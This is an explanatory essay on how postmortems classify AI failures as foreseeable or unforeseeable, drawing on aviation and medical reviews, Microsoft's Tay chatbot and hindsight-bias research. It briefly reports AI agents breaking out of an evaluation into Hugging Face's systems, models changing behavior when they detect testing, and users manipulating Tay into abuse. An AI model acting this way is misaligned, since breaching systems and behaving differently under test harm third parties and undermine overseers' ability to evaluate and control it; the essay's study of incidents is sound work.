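# How postmortems classify AI failures as foreseeable or unforeseeable

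## Who writes accounts of AI failures, and what the accounts are for

A postmortem is a written account of what went wrong, why, and what will change. Air crash investigators, hospitals and software companies have long written them, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do too. Outside investigators, journalists and the editors of public databases also write about the same AI failures. Many of these accounts include a judgment that nobody could have foreseen the failure, or that somebody did foresee it and nobody acted.

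In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a digital repository of AI technology, and called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. In the same month, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that many recent AI incidents had been "preventable with existing methods". Their text came out of a conference in May, before the break-in. Readers tend to take "unprecedented" as an excuse and "preventable" as an accusation, but both could be true of one event, since known precautions can stop something that has never happened before.

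When a writer describes an AI failure as unforeseeable or as foretold, we can ask what exactly the writer is claiming, whether the claim is true, and what follows from making it for blame, the law and later work on safety. The answers depend partly on who the writer is, what they could see, and the conventions of the genre.

### From crash inquiries to the blameless review

Aviation has the strictest convention. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, allows crash investigations only to aim at preventing further accidents. Under its *Annex 13* (2024), investigators do not apportion blame or liability. Courts and administrative bodies may still do so, but their proceedings must stay separate from the safety investigation, according to ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015).

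Medicine began studying its failures by reviewing cases of patients who had died or been injured. Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon at the start of the twentieth century, wanted every hospital to follow each patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked, and then to ask "If not, why not?", as the Society of Hospital Medicine quotes him. In 1935, a committee in Philadelphia began examining deaths under anesthesia. The morbidity and mortality conference, a meeting at which doctors review deaths and complications, grew out of such efforts. For much of its history, the conference focused on the individual surgeon's performance, but attention has since shifted to the hospital as a system. In *Improving surgery* (2021), a surgeon grants that this shift exposed real flaws in clinical care but asks whether it has gone too far.

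Software engineers adopted both the practice and the word. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the steps taken to end it, its root causes, and the follow-up actions that should prevent a repeat. Teams decide in advance what will trigger one, such as data loss, a long outage, or a fault that the monitoring missed and a person found. Senior engineers review the draft, and the finished text goes to as many colleagues as could learn from it.

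The writer of a "blameless" postmortem assumes that everyone involved had good intentions and "did the right thing with the information they had", and then looks for the reasons why that information was incomplete or wrong. Google traces this attitude to healthcare and avionics, although surgeons' conferences long concentrated on the individual surgeon. At a company meeting in 2014, a Google engineer described a release of his that took down a critical service for four minutes before he rolled it back. He received a round of applause and two bonuses from his peers.

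John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, made a practical case for not punishing engineers over what they report in a 2012 post, which he later republished on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. He argued that engineers who expect punishment leave out details, so managers know less about how people really do the work, hidden faults stay hidden, and the accident happens again. Etsy therefore let engineers describe, without fear of reprisal, what they had done and when, what effects they saw, and what they had expected and assumed. Allspaw wants to know why an action made sense to the person at the time, because he reasons that nobody takes an action that makes no sense to them.

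He also borrows the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's list of what people believe just before an accident: that the event is impossible, that it has no connection with what they are doing, or that the result they want is well worth the risk. A writer who reports both the first and the last as "surprise" hides the fact that a person who thought the risk worthwhile had foreseen the event, while a person who thought it impossible had not.

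Blameless reviews do not all have the same purpose. In *Debriefing Facilitation Guide*, Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg (2016) complain that traditional investigators list things that did not happen, such as an engineer not checking or not paying attention, and then treat them as the "cause" of what did happen. They tell the person leading a review to gather descriptions and keep conflicting versions separate instead of merging them into one story, and not to look for causes. They do not consider a list of repairs the goal either. Google, by contrast, wants reviews to produce root causes and an action plan.

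The assumption that people acted well on what they knew is a rule for writing postmortems, which the reviewer adopts before looking at any evidence. A reviewer who follows it cannot conclude that an engineer should have known better, and instead asks why the organization had not got the information to that engineer. This seems worthwhile inside a company because it gets people to talk. It is less so when the company publishes the account and its own foresight is in question, because the company is then giving itself the benefit of the doubt.

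### Some terms from AI

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. Most current models learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, as older software did. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that shape its output, based on examples. Because nobody writes the resulting behavior line by line, surprises are more common than in most engineering. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities.

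An evaluation is a systematic test of a model's capabilities, vulnerabilities or possible effects. Developers run evaluations before and after release. Test scores alone do not reliably predict how a model will perform in the world, and some recent models can recognize when they are being tested and change their behavior, as Bengio and colleagues report.

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, with little or no human oversight. It may create files, act on websites or hand tasks to other agents. An agent that goes wrong can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot that goes wrong produces text that a person may or may not act on. Developers therefore often train and test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that limits what the agent can reach, for instance by cutting off the internet.

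Misalignment is model behavior that departs from what the developers or users intended. People can disagree about whose intentions count, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* extends the definition to the intentions of particular communities or of society as a whole. If an agent gets out of a sandbox, one writer may call it misalignment, which leads readers to look for a fault in the agent, while another may call it a security failure, which leads them to look for a fault in the sandbox. Both may be right, but the two failures could have had different warning signs, and different people could have noticed them.

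### Four kinds of account

The developer sees more of an AI failure than anyone else. Its staff can read the logs, the transcripts of what an agent did and often the reasoning the model wrote out. They also have the company's internal messages and old test results, where evidence of an earlier warning would most likely be found. OpenAI published one such developer's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a longer technical report, after consulting outside advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its understanding of events. Customers, regulators, investors, rival developers and safety researchers all have reasons to read such an account, and the company would like to look candid and competent to all of them. It may also worry that an admission will be used against it in a lawsuit. Describing the failure as new to everybody helps with both concerns.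 OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, which may well be accurate, but the phrase also presents one company's failure as news about the technology in general.

Developers also have an incomplete view of failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some harms are spread so thinly over many users that a provider may never detect them. A developer's report that it saw no sign of trouble therefore depends partly on where it looked.

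An outside investigator can correct for the developer's interest, but only as far as access allows. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research investigated the behavior of OpenAI's agents in the same incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, with the models' raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. Three investigators worked at its offices for a total of six days, according to the statement that beSpacific (2026) reposted under the same title. The agreement covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together, but not how effective the safeguards were, how far the security breach extended or how good OpenAI's own inquiry was. Nearly all the data came from the week of July 7 to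 13.

Those limits matter for foreseeability because warnings come before a failure, and an investigator with data only from the week of the failure can say little about the earlier months, when someone might have seen it coming. The investigators were open about the limits, and nobody should read their silence on a point outside the agreement as a finding in OpenAI's favor.

Air crash investigators have rights of access, whereas METR and Redwood had what OpenAI agreed to give them. A state runs the crash inquiry, and even a state whose only connection with the crash is that its citizens were on board may appoint an expert. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, that expert has a right to visit the scene, see the factual information that the investigating state releases, and receive the final report.

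An investigator's main asset is a reputation for independence. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but they need developers to give them access again, which is a reason for tact. Funders also now support incident investigation. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly for such work. Readers of the accounts include the developer, which may learn something about its own models, as well as regulators and other researchers who want to check the company's version.

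Journalists write for the public and usually start with what the parties have released. The reporter for Fortune (2026) had a 23-page report from Hugging Face, to which OpenAI had contributed, and a seven-point update from OpenAI, which is far less than an investigator gets. But reporters can also call former employees or find old memos that no company would have chosen to publish, and evidence of an ignored warning may well reach the public that way. Dramatic stories attract readers, and although errors damage a news outlet's credibility, corrections seldom reach as many people as the original headline.

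Headlines about the same event can differ widely. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident under the title "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which presents the companies as partners and identifies no culprit. In the headline of Fatimah's report for the German broadcaster DW a day later, the culprit is a model that "went rogue and hacked startup". Fatimah quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called it "a significant security incident". A reader of either headline could still have no idea what anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect.

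Database entries and regulatory filings are shorter and more uniform, and they make it possible to compare failures. Anyone can submit reports to the AI Incident Database, a public collection whose editors keep a leaderboard of submitters to encourage more. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news media. The writer of an entry therefore rarely knows more than the press did and has no internal logs to consult. Researchers use the entries to count incidents and look for patterns. The writer has little at stake apart from accuracy, but any slant in the original coverage can carry over into the entry.

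The law can require a developer to report its own AI failures to a regulator by a deadline. Sidhu and colleagues compare these deadlines. The European Union's AI Act allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days after a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents. In California, a developer of the most capable models has fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer has inside knowledge but little time to use it, and has good reason to disclose no more than the law requires. To allow for the short deadlines, the European Commission's template starts with what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definite root causes to a final report. A company could provide both initial answers without saying whether anyone had expected the failure.

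The definition of an incident also affects which events get recorded. The EU definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. California's definition, which New York has adopted, also covers cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed. Most other near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, fall outside both laws. Near misses are often the best warning available, and other high-risk industries collect reports of them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI. If a developer later writes that there were no warning signs of a failure, outsiders may have no shared record to check that claim against.

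## What it means to call a failure foreseeable

A writer who calls a failure foreseeable claims that someone could have anticipated it. The claim is incomplete unless the writer specifies who could have anticipated the failure, when, from what information, and in how much detail. Two people who agree on the facts of a case may still disagree about whether the failure was foreseeable because they assume different answers to these questions.

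### The four blanks

A failure may be foreseeable to the team that built the system, the company that employs the team, the research field, or a reasonable outsider, meaning a sensible person with no inside knowledge. The team knows its own design best, but another department may have seen the problem before, and a researcher elsewhere may have published a warning that nobody at the company read. An outsider who knows nothing about the software may still know how strangers behave on the internet. Courts have their own tests of what a reasonable party could foresee.

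The date matters because people learn more over time, sometimes within hours. A failure that nobody could have anticipated at a morning launch may be easy to anticipate by the afternoon.

Whether a failure was foreseeable depends on what people could have found out by looking, as well as what they already knew. *Foresight for ethical AI* (Dorton, Ministero et al., 2023) recommends the premortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has already failed. Each member has two minutes to think of reasons, and a facilitator then goes around the group until nobody has a new one. Earlier premortems identified risks such as people acting in bad faith. Dorton and colleagues expect premortems to produce a reasonable set of risks, though not an exhaustive one. A developer who never thought of a risk therefore has a weaker excuse if a short meeting would probably have brought it up.

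The level of detail used to describe a failure causes the most confusion. A failure can be described as a general kind, such as users getting a chatbot to post abuse, or as a particular instance, such as the abuse that certain users got it to post on a certain day. There are many levels in between, and a writer can get almost any verdict by choosing among them. Every failure is foreseeable if the kind is "the software will do something unexpected", and none is if the instance includes the exact words of each message. A sensible level is one at which somebody could have chosen a precaution. "Users will try to make the bot repeat slurs" is detailed enough because an engineer can act on it without knowing which users or which slurs.

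### Foreseen, probable, preventable and inevitable

A failure can be foreseeable even if nobody foresaw it. In 2014, Anthony Garvan released a game in which players guessed whether they were chatting with a person or with a bot that learned from earlier conversations. A handful of players spammed the bot with racist messages. Garvan found out when he greeted it and it answered with a slur, according to a Washington Post article that NDTV republished. He apparently had not anticipated this, but he could have, because he knew the bot reused what players typed.

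A foreseeable event can be very improbable. An engineer may foresee that a pump and its backup could both fail during a flood, and rightly judge this unlikely. People often call such an event a "perfect storm", which PR Newswire's *Government, Industry Can Better Manage Risks Of Very Rare Catastrophic Events* describes as rare but known events that happen together by chance.

A geologist can foresee that a tsunami will one day strike a coast but cannot stop the wave. Foresight can still reduce the damage. In the prologue to *The Black Swan*, the risk writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb points out that if people had expected the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, fewer would have lived in its path and there would have been a warning system. Anyone who calls a disaster unpreventable should therefore specify whether they mean the event or the harm.

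A failure can be foreseeable without being inevitable. Taleb imagines a legislator whose law requires locked, bulletproof doors in every cockpit from September 10, 2001. The law would have prevented the September 11 attacks. The legislator would have foreseen an event that never happened, and the public would probably have thought the doors were a waste of money.

### Three popular labels

People who write about disasters often use a ready-made label instead of spelling out the details. The best-known label is Taleb's "black swan", named after a bird that people in the Old World did not believe in until they reached Australia. Taleb says a black swan lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility; it has an extreme impact; and people invent explanations afterwards that make it look predictable. The third attribute rules out few events,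 since people explain almost everything after the fact.

A writer who calls a failure a black swan usually implies that nobody is at fault, because nobody could have expected it. Taleb, however, insists in a footnote that a black swan is "not an objective phenomenon" and depends on what the observer knows. The September 11 attacks were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. He also wants people to worry less about predicting rare events and more about building things that can survive them. On that view, a company could be blameless for failing to predict an accident and still be at fault for building something so fragile.

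In *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”*, Paté-Cornell (2012) complains that people in government and industry have used both metaphors as excuses to wait for an accident before managing the risk. This complaint leaves open whether some events deserve the labels.

*Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (Bazerman, 2006) defines a predictable surprise as an event that catches an organization off guard although its leaders already had all the information they needed to anticipate it. Bazerman developed this definition with Michael Watkins, and MDWiki's *Predictable surprise* lists their criteria: at least some people are aware of the problem, it is getting worse, and it is likely to become a crisis eventually, but the main decision-makers have not made it a priority or have responded too slowly to prevent severe damage.

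Bazerman gives two definitions. In the body of the article, leaders were aware of the information, while in the abstract it was only available to them. The difference matters for fault because leaders who were aware of a danger neglected it, but those who only had the information available may never have seen it. Speaking to the Harvard Gazette (2014), Bazerman put the question as "did I not notice or did I notice and not act?" and thought the answer was often somewhere in the middle.

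Bazerman and Taleb disagree about whether the attacks of September 11, 2001 were foreseeable. Taleb argues that if the risk had been reasonably conceivable on September 10, airplanes would have had locked cockpit doors and the attack would not have happened. Bazerman points to what the US government already knew. Terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. In 1994, hijackers tried to turn an Air France plane into a missile aimed at the Eiffel Tower. In 1995, the government learned of a failed plot to hijack eleven airliners and crash a light plane full of explosives into CIA headquarters. Official reports had also described lax screening at airports.

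Bazerman grants that nobody had foreseen the details of the attacks, such as the number of planes and the cities they would strike, and that perhaps nobody could have. He and Taleb therefore largely agree about these particular attacks. Bazerman seems to have the better argument about whether attacks of this kind were foreseeable, even though he drew up his list afterward. Taleb assumes that people act on any risk they can reasonably conceive of, but some officials had conceived of this one and the weaknesses remained.

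A writer who calls an event a predictable surprise is blaming the leaders, and Bazerman writes that those in Washington "failed miserably". But he and Watkins also argue, according to West's summary of their article in *Best In Brief*, that leaders cannot always be blamed for lack of foresight. Leaders have to recognize a threat, give it priority and then mobilize people against it. Never recognizing a threat is a different failure from recognizing it and giving it low priority.

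The third label, "unknown unknowns", became famous when Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, used it in 2002. Loch's *From unknowns to black swans* counts the companion term, "known unknowns", among the catchphrases of risk management. A known unknown is a gap that people are aware of, such as the date of the next earthquake, while an unknown unknown is something they have not thought to ask about. Unlike a black swan, an unknown unknown need not have an extreme impact.

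People treat "unknown unknown" as the most complete excuse of the three labels, since nobody can look for an answer to a question that has not occurred to them. But again it matters whose knowledge we mean, because one company may routinely guard against a failure that another has never thought of.

### Microsoft's chatbot Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. A few hours later, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to its account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language, according to a history in the AI Incident Database. Tay sent more than 95,000 tweets in 16 hours, and a troubling share of them were abusive. Ethics Unwrapped's *IA y confianza* (2025), a teaching case from the University of Texas, explains that Tay had a "repeat after me" option, which made it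 easy for users to dictate what it said. Tay also picked up claims from conversation. After a user suggested that Jews were probably behind the September 11 attacks, it soon stated this as a fact. Microsoft deleted the worst tweets and then took Tay offline, less than a day after the launch.

Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), an apology by corporate vice president Peter Lee, describes a kind of abuse the company had foreseen, but in a specific form it had missed. Lee wrote that Microsoft had "prepared for many types of abuses of the system" but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He said the preparation included a lot of filtering, stress tests and user studies with diverse groups, and he took full responsibility for not seeing the possibility ahead of time.

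Outside sources give some support to the first half of that account. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* describes how Tay had prepared answers on certain sensitive topics, such as the death of Eric Garner, a Black man whom a New York police officer had put in a chokehold. Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide* reports that the team behind XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, had also taken measures to screen out objectionable material. At least some people at the company therefore knew that users could get a chatbot to produce such material.

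The second half is harder to assess because, as Fortune (2016) noted, Lee did not explain what the oversight was. If he meant the "repeat after me" option, a tester could have found the problem by typing one sentence. If he meant a coordinated campaign by 4chan users, it would have been harder to anticipate and much harder to rehearse.

People who made bots as a hobby or as art had meanwhile published a good deal about keeping them from being offensive. In September 2013, two and a half years before Tay, Kazemi released a free filter that any programmer could add to a bot (*New npm package for bot-makers*, 2013). It checks text against a list of racist, sexist and ableist words. It blocks any word that contains a slur, even by accident, so it also blocks "homogenous" and "Pakistan". Kazemi accepted losing a few harmless words because people keep coining new slurs from old ones. He also warned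 that no filter is perfect.

Tay's failure also had a public precedent. In February 2015, Coca-Cola withdrew a Twitter campaign that used an algorithm to turn tweets into cheerful pictures, after the media company Gawker tricked it into posting parts of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* (Gayle, 2015, *Coca-Cola pulls ad campaign after Mein Kampf stunt*). A month before Tay's launch, *Botifesto* (Woolley, boyd and colleagues, 2016) said that bots may do things their creators did not anticipate, and asked bot makers to be thoughtful about what they release.

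The day after Tay's launch, Fortune (2016) wrote that Microsoft apparently had no automated filter on specific terms such as racist labels. This is hard to reconcile with Lee's claim of "a lot of filtering", unless Microsoft had filtered topics rather than words. Kazemi's list would have stopped many slurs, but probably not Tay's tweet declaring that Hitler was right, which contains no slur. Bot makers had therefore published a remedy for only part of the failure.

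### How the verdict on Tay changes

Microsoft says Tay's team did not foresee this particular attack. Without knowing what the oversight was, we can't judge whether the team could have foreseen the attack before the launch from its own tests.

The same team, by the same date, had foreseen abuse in general and prepared for it. Most of Microsoft's critics asked about something in between, which was users getting the bot to say racist things in public. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson wrote in *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016) that Microsoft "certainly should have known better" because the state of the art was higher, although she gave the company credit for owning its mistake. A writer for MIT Technology Review took the view of a reasonable outsider and argued that nobody at Microsoft should have been surprised, because people act horribly online all the time. Both critics wrote after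 the event, but the filter and the Coca-Cola case, which were public before it, support them.

Some apparent early warnings became available too late. Garvan's game went wrong in 2014, but he revealed this only after Tay had failed. A critic who counts it as a warning that Microsoft ignored is mistakenly using the date the game went wrong instead of the date Garvan disclosed it.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, recall their 2008 warning that not knowing how a learning program will eventually behave does not excuse the people who deploy it. They accept that Tay's developers may not have anticipated this particular risk, but argue that the developers "should have anticipated that Tay might behave in a way they did not anticipate". On this view, developers of learning software know that there will be surprises and should treat them as a known unknown.

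This is a fair reason for caution, but it is too broad as a test of foresight because every developer of learning software would fail it, however careful. Whether such software is unpredictable by nature is a separate dispute. Miller and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that people at Microsoft should have monitored Tay closely for at least its first 24 hours. They say the public would then have seen none of the offensive tweets, which seems optimistic for a bot that sent around 100 tweets a minute, unless staff held each one back for review. Even so, their argument is useful because it moves the test of foresight to after the launch. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the attack on the morning of the launch, but anyone who later read the call on 4chan to flood Tay could have.

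Bot makers also disagreed over whether Microsoft could have prevented the abuse. Parker Higgins, a bot maker quoted in Model View Culture, thought it easy to stop a bot from using slurs: "You just add one more line." Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who ran a bot, told Popular Science for *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* that people could make most reply bots produce incendiary tweets and that the owner couldn't control it. Champandard's point is partly a defense of Microsoft, but it also makes this kind of failure more foreseeable. In *Ethical bot-making*, the bot maker mewo2 says that developers in that position should sometimes not build the bot.

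The verdict that best fits Tay is that Microsoft knew about this kind of failure but, by its own account, did not foresee this particular instance. There is no record of whether the people who approved the launch had heard of Kazemi's filter or the Coca-Cola case. If they had not, a second verdict also applies, because some people knew of a remedy but those who approved the launch did not.

### Four possible verdicts

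Each verdict below holds for a particular party on a particular date, so more than one can be true of the same failure.

| Verdict | Example | What to ask about fault |
|---|---|---|
| Kind known, instance known | Tay, for someone who had read the 4chan post while the bot was still online | Could this person have acted, and why did they not? |
| Kind known, instance unknown | Tay, for Microsoft before the launch, by its own account | Were the precautions good enough for the kind? |
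| Neither known | Black swans, for people in the Old World before they reached Australia | Could anyone have found out at a reasonable cost? |
| Known to some, but not to those who decided | Kazemi's filter, if nobody who approved Tay had heard of it | Why did the knowledge not reach them? |

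## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of foresight

Almost everyone who judges whether a failure was foreseeable already knows that it happened. Psychologists have found that this knowledge makes an event look more predictable than it did beforehand, an effect called hindsight bias. For example, the critics who said that Microsoft should have known better were writing after Tay had failed, and so was the Microsoft vice president who called the failure an oversight.

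Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a doctor who misses a tumor on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A second doctor, who has seen a later X-ray in which the tumor is unmistakable, testifies that the first should have spotted it. The later X-ray is useful for treating the patient now, but it is a poor guide to what the first doctor could see. Roese and Vohs therefore welcome hindsight for planning but distrust it for judging past decisions. The writer of a postmortem usually has to plan for the future and judge past decisions in the same document.

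### A war with four endings

This research began with a 1975 paper, later reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Fischhoff had students read a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It gave reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were brave and knew how to fight in the mountains. The older British commanders were used to war in the plains, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

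In one version of the experiment, 100 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, in five groups of 20, read a passage about events that could have ended in four ways. One group read only the passage. The other four groups were each told that a different ending had really happened, so three of them were given a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been in light of the passage.

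| Ending | Average estimate by students who read no ending | Average estimate by students who read that this ending had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British did win, but the estimates also rose for the three false endings, so the students can't simply have been recalling history.

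Fischhoff repeated the experiment with a second group of students and with other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in psychotherapy. This gave 24 comparisons, and the estimate rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The 23-point rise for a British victory was the largest, so it overstates the usual effect. Only 2.1% of the students who read an ending gave it a probability of 100%.

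The ending also changed how important the facts in the passage seemed to students, who rated each one on a seven-point scale. In the Hebrew version, the officers' slowness to learn caution scored 4.28 among students who read no ending, 5.78 among those who read that the British won, and 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas won. Knowing about an accident may likewise change which old messages seem important to someone searching them for missed warnings.

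The students may not have made a mistake. Fischhoff admits that nobody can say what the right probability for a unique war would be, and that people may properly learn something about colonial wars from hearing how one ended. The second experiment answers part of this objection. Students read an ending but were told to answer as if they had not known it. They still rated its probability an average of 9.2 points higher than students who did not know the ending, so the instruction had very little effect. In the third experiment, students who had read an ending guessed what students who had not read it had answered, and overestimated by 8.7 points. A reviewer faces the same task when judging what an engineer could have foreseen.

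The results were weaker for the Gurkha war. Students who tried to ignore their knowledge of a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8%, almost the same as the 29.4% from students who did not know the outcome. Those who tried to ignore a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate without a peace settlement, rated that outcome slightly less likely than students who did not know. Fischhoff saw no apparent reason for this other than sampling error.

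### How large the effect is

Researchers have since used two main designs. Fischhoff's, called the hypothetical design, compares people who know the outcome with others who do not. In the memory design, the same people make a prediction before the event and try to recall that prediction afterwards. In early 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

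Attempts to replicate the 1975 study have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The replication atlas behind FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* also lists two failed replications, by Pinto in 2024 and by Seda and colleagues in 2025, who conclude that the original has "low replicability".

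These failures are a reason for caution, but two meta-analyses covering many other studies found an effect on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment, which they call small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.03. The two results nearly agree, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are of equal size. An effect of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know the outcome give a higher estimate than the average person who does not, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

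Christensen-Szalanski and Willham calculated that hindsight bias would change the decisions of at most 7 to 27% of people, and possibly none, depending on the task and on what people learn about the outcome. A verdict of "they should have known" therefore can't be dismissed merely because the writer knew the outcome. The bias matters most when the verdict would have been close without it.

The average effect may overstate or understate hindsight bias in postmortems. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, like those in postmortems, than for general-knowledge questions. But Roese and Vohs report that people show more hindsight bias when they have a good causal story. A surprising outcome can also increase the bias if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. Postmortem writers look for such an explanation, and a better one may make the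 failure look more obvious to readers.

### "I said so", "it had to happen" and "I knew it would"

In *How many hindsight biases are there*, Blank, Nestler and colleagues argue that researchers have treated three partly independent effects as one. People misremember what they predicted, come to feel that the event was bound to happen, and come to feel that it was foreseeable. Blank and colleagues found evidence for this division in studies of political elections. Roese and Vohs accept it but arrange the three effects as levels, with memory at the bottom and foreseeability at the top, so that people who believe they could have foreseen an event also tend to believe it was inevitable. Roese and Vohs concede that the evidence for this arrangement is still sparse.

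All three can affect a postmortem, but at different stages. Distorted memory is a danger when an investigator asks staff what they expected. According to *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, this distortion depends on the same things as memory in general, such as how deeply people took in the original judgment and how long ago they made it. Interviewing people early therefore helps, and having messages and test plans from the time helps more. A sense of inevitability comes from putting the causes in order, so it is likely to grow as the writer works on the timeline.

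The judgment of whether a failure was foreseeable is most vulnerable to the third component of hindsight bias, the feeling that somebody could have seen the failure coming. Good records protect less against this component than against the other two. A complete log shows what an engineer saw, but the reader still has to imagine how someone who didn't know the outcome would have interpreted it.

Separating inevitability from foreseeability also makes sense of some statements that seem contradictory. A developer may write that this sort of accident was bound to happen to some company eventually, and also that its own staff could not have foreseen it. Roese and Vohs discuss the suggestion that a bad outcome can seem more inevitable because people look for its causes, and less foreseeable because they protect their self-esteem.

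### Judging a precaution and judging a decision

Most of these experiments ask for probabilities, whereas a postmortem more often contains a judgment about what somebody should have done. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) studied such a judgment in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, using a slide show about a drawbridge and a flood. One group decided whether a city should pay for operators for the bridge during the coming winter. Two other groups acted as jurors after ice had destroyed the bridge. All three groups heard the same expert testimony (Stetson University, *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 2023), but the jurors also heard lawyers argue about whether the city was liable.

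Only 24% of the first group thought the city should hire the tenders. According to Temple Law School's article of the same title (2023), 56.9% of the jurors said it should have hired them. The gap is about 0.8 standard deviations by a common conversion, twice the average that Guilbault and colleagues found. Bigus and Georgiou summarize later studies in which people who knew of the damage rated it as more foreseeable and the defendant as more negligent.

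Kamin and Rachlinski's result may reflect more than a change in how likely the flood seemed. The planners were considering a wage bill, while the jurors were considering a bridge that had already been ruined, so a juror could agree with the planners about how unlikely the flood had been and still feel that somebody ought to pay for the damage.

Psychologists call this second effect outcome bias. People judge a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even though they know exactly what the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to students, who understood that they had all the relevant information available to the person deciding. In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and extend his life expectancy by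 five years, but it carried a stated risk of death during surgery. The students rated the thinking behind such decisions as better when the outcome was good.

The operation case came from an experiment with only 20 people, but the result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, also includes the case, with ratings from −3 ("a very bad decision") to 3 ("an excellent decision"). The average rating there was 1.66 when the patient lived and 0.88 when he died. The stated risk was apparently lower in the version where he died, 2% instead of 8%, which should have made the decision look better.

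Even after the death, the average rating of the physician's decision stayed on the positive side of the scale. People marked the decision down by less than one step out of seven for an outcome the physician could not have known.

Better probability estimates will not eliminate outcome bias. A reviewer may correctly conclude that a developer saw a 2% risk and had good reason to accept it, but still condemn the decision because the failure occurred. Excusing a reckless launch because it went well is perhaps more dangerous, since such a launch may never get a postmortem.

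### When the people responsible deny foresight

Hindsight bias can lead people to exaggerate how foreseeable a failure was, but those responsible often have a reason to understate it. Roese and Vohs point out that a person who says "I never could have seen it coming" is in effect absolving themselves of blame. They cite studies, including Mark and Mellor (1991) and several by Pezzo, in which people showed less hindsight bias after bad outcomes than after good ones.

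Other studies found the reverse. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election for prime minister, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. Roese and Vohs think the difference may depend on whether people felt in control of the outcome. People who felt in control, as after a setback at work, protect their self-esteem by saying nobody could have known. Those who were only watching, like voters or sports fans, can protect it by saying they knew all along.

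This explanation fits the parties to an AI failure rather well, since the developer was in control and outside critics and journalists were mostly bystanders. If the same pattern holds, the two sides could read the same records honestly and still disagree, with the developer leaning toward "nobody could have known" and the critics toward "they should have known". Averaging the two judgments would not reliably give the right answer, because the two distortions may not be equally large.

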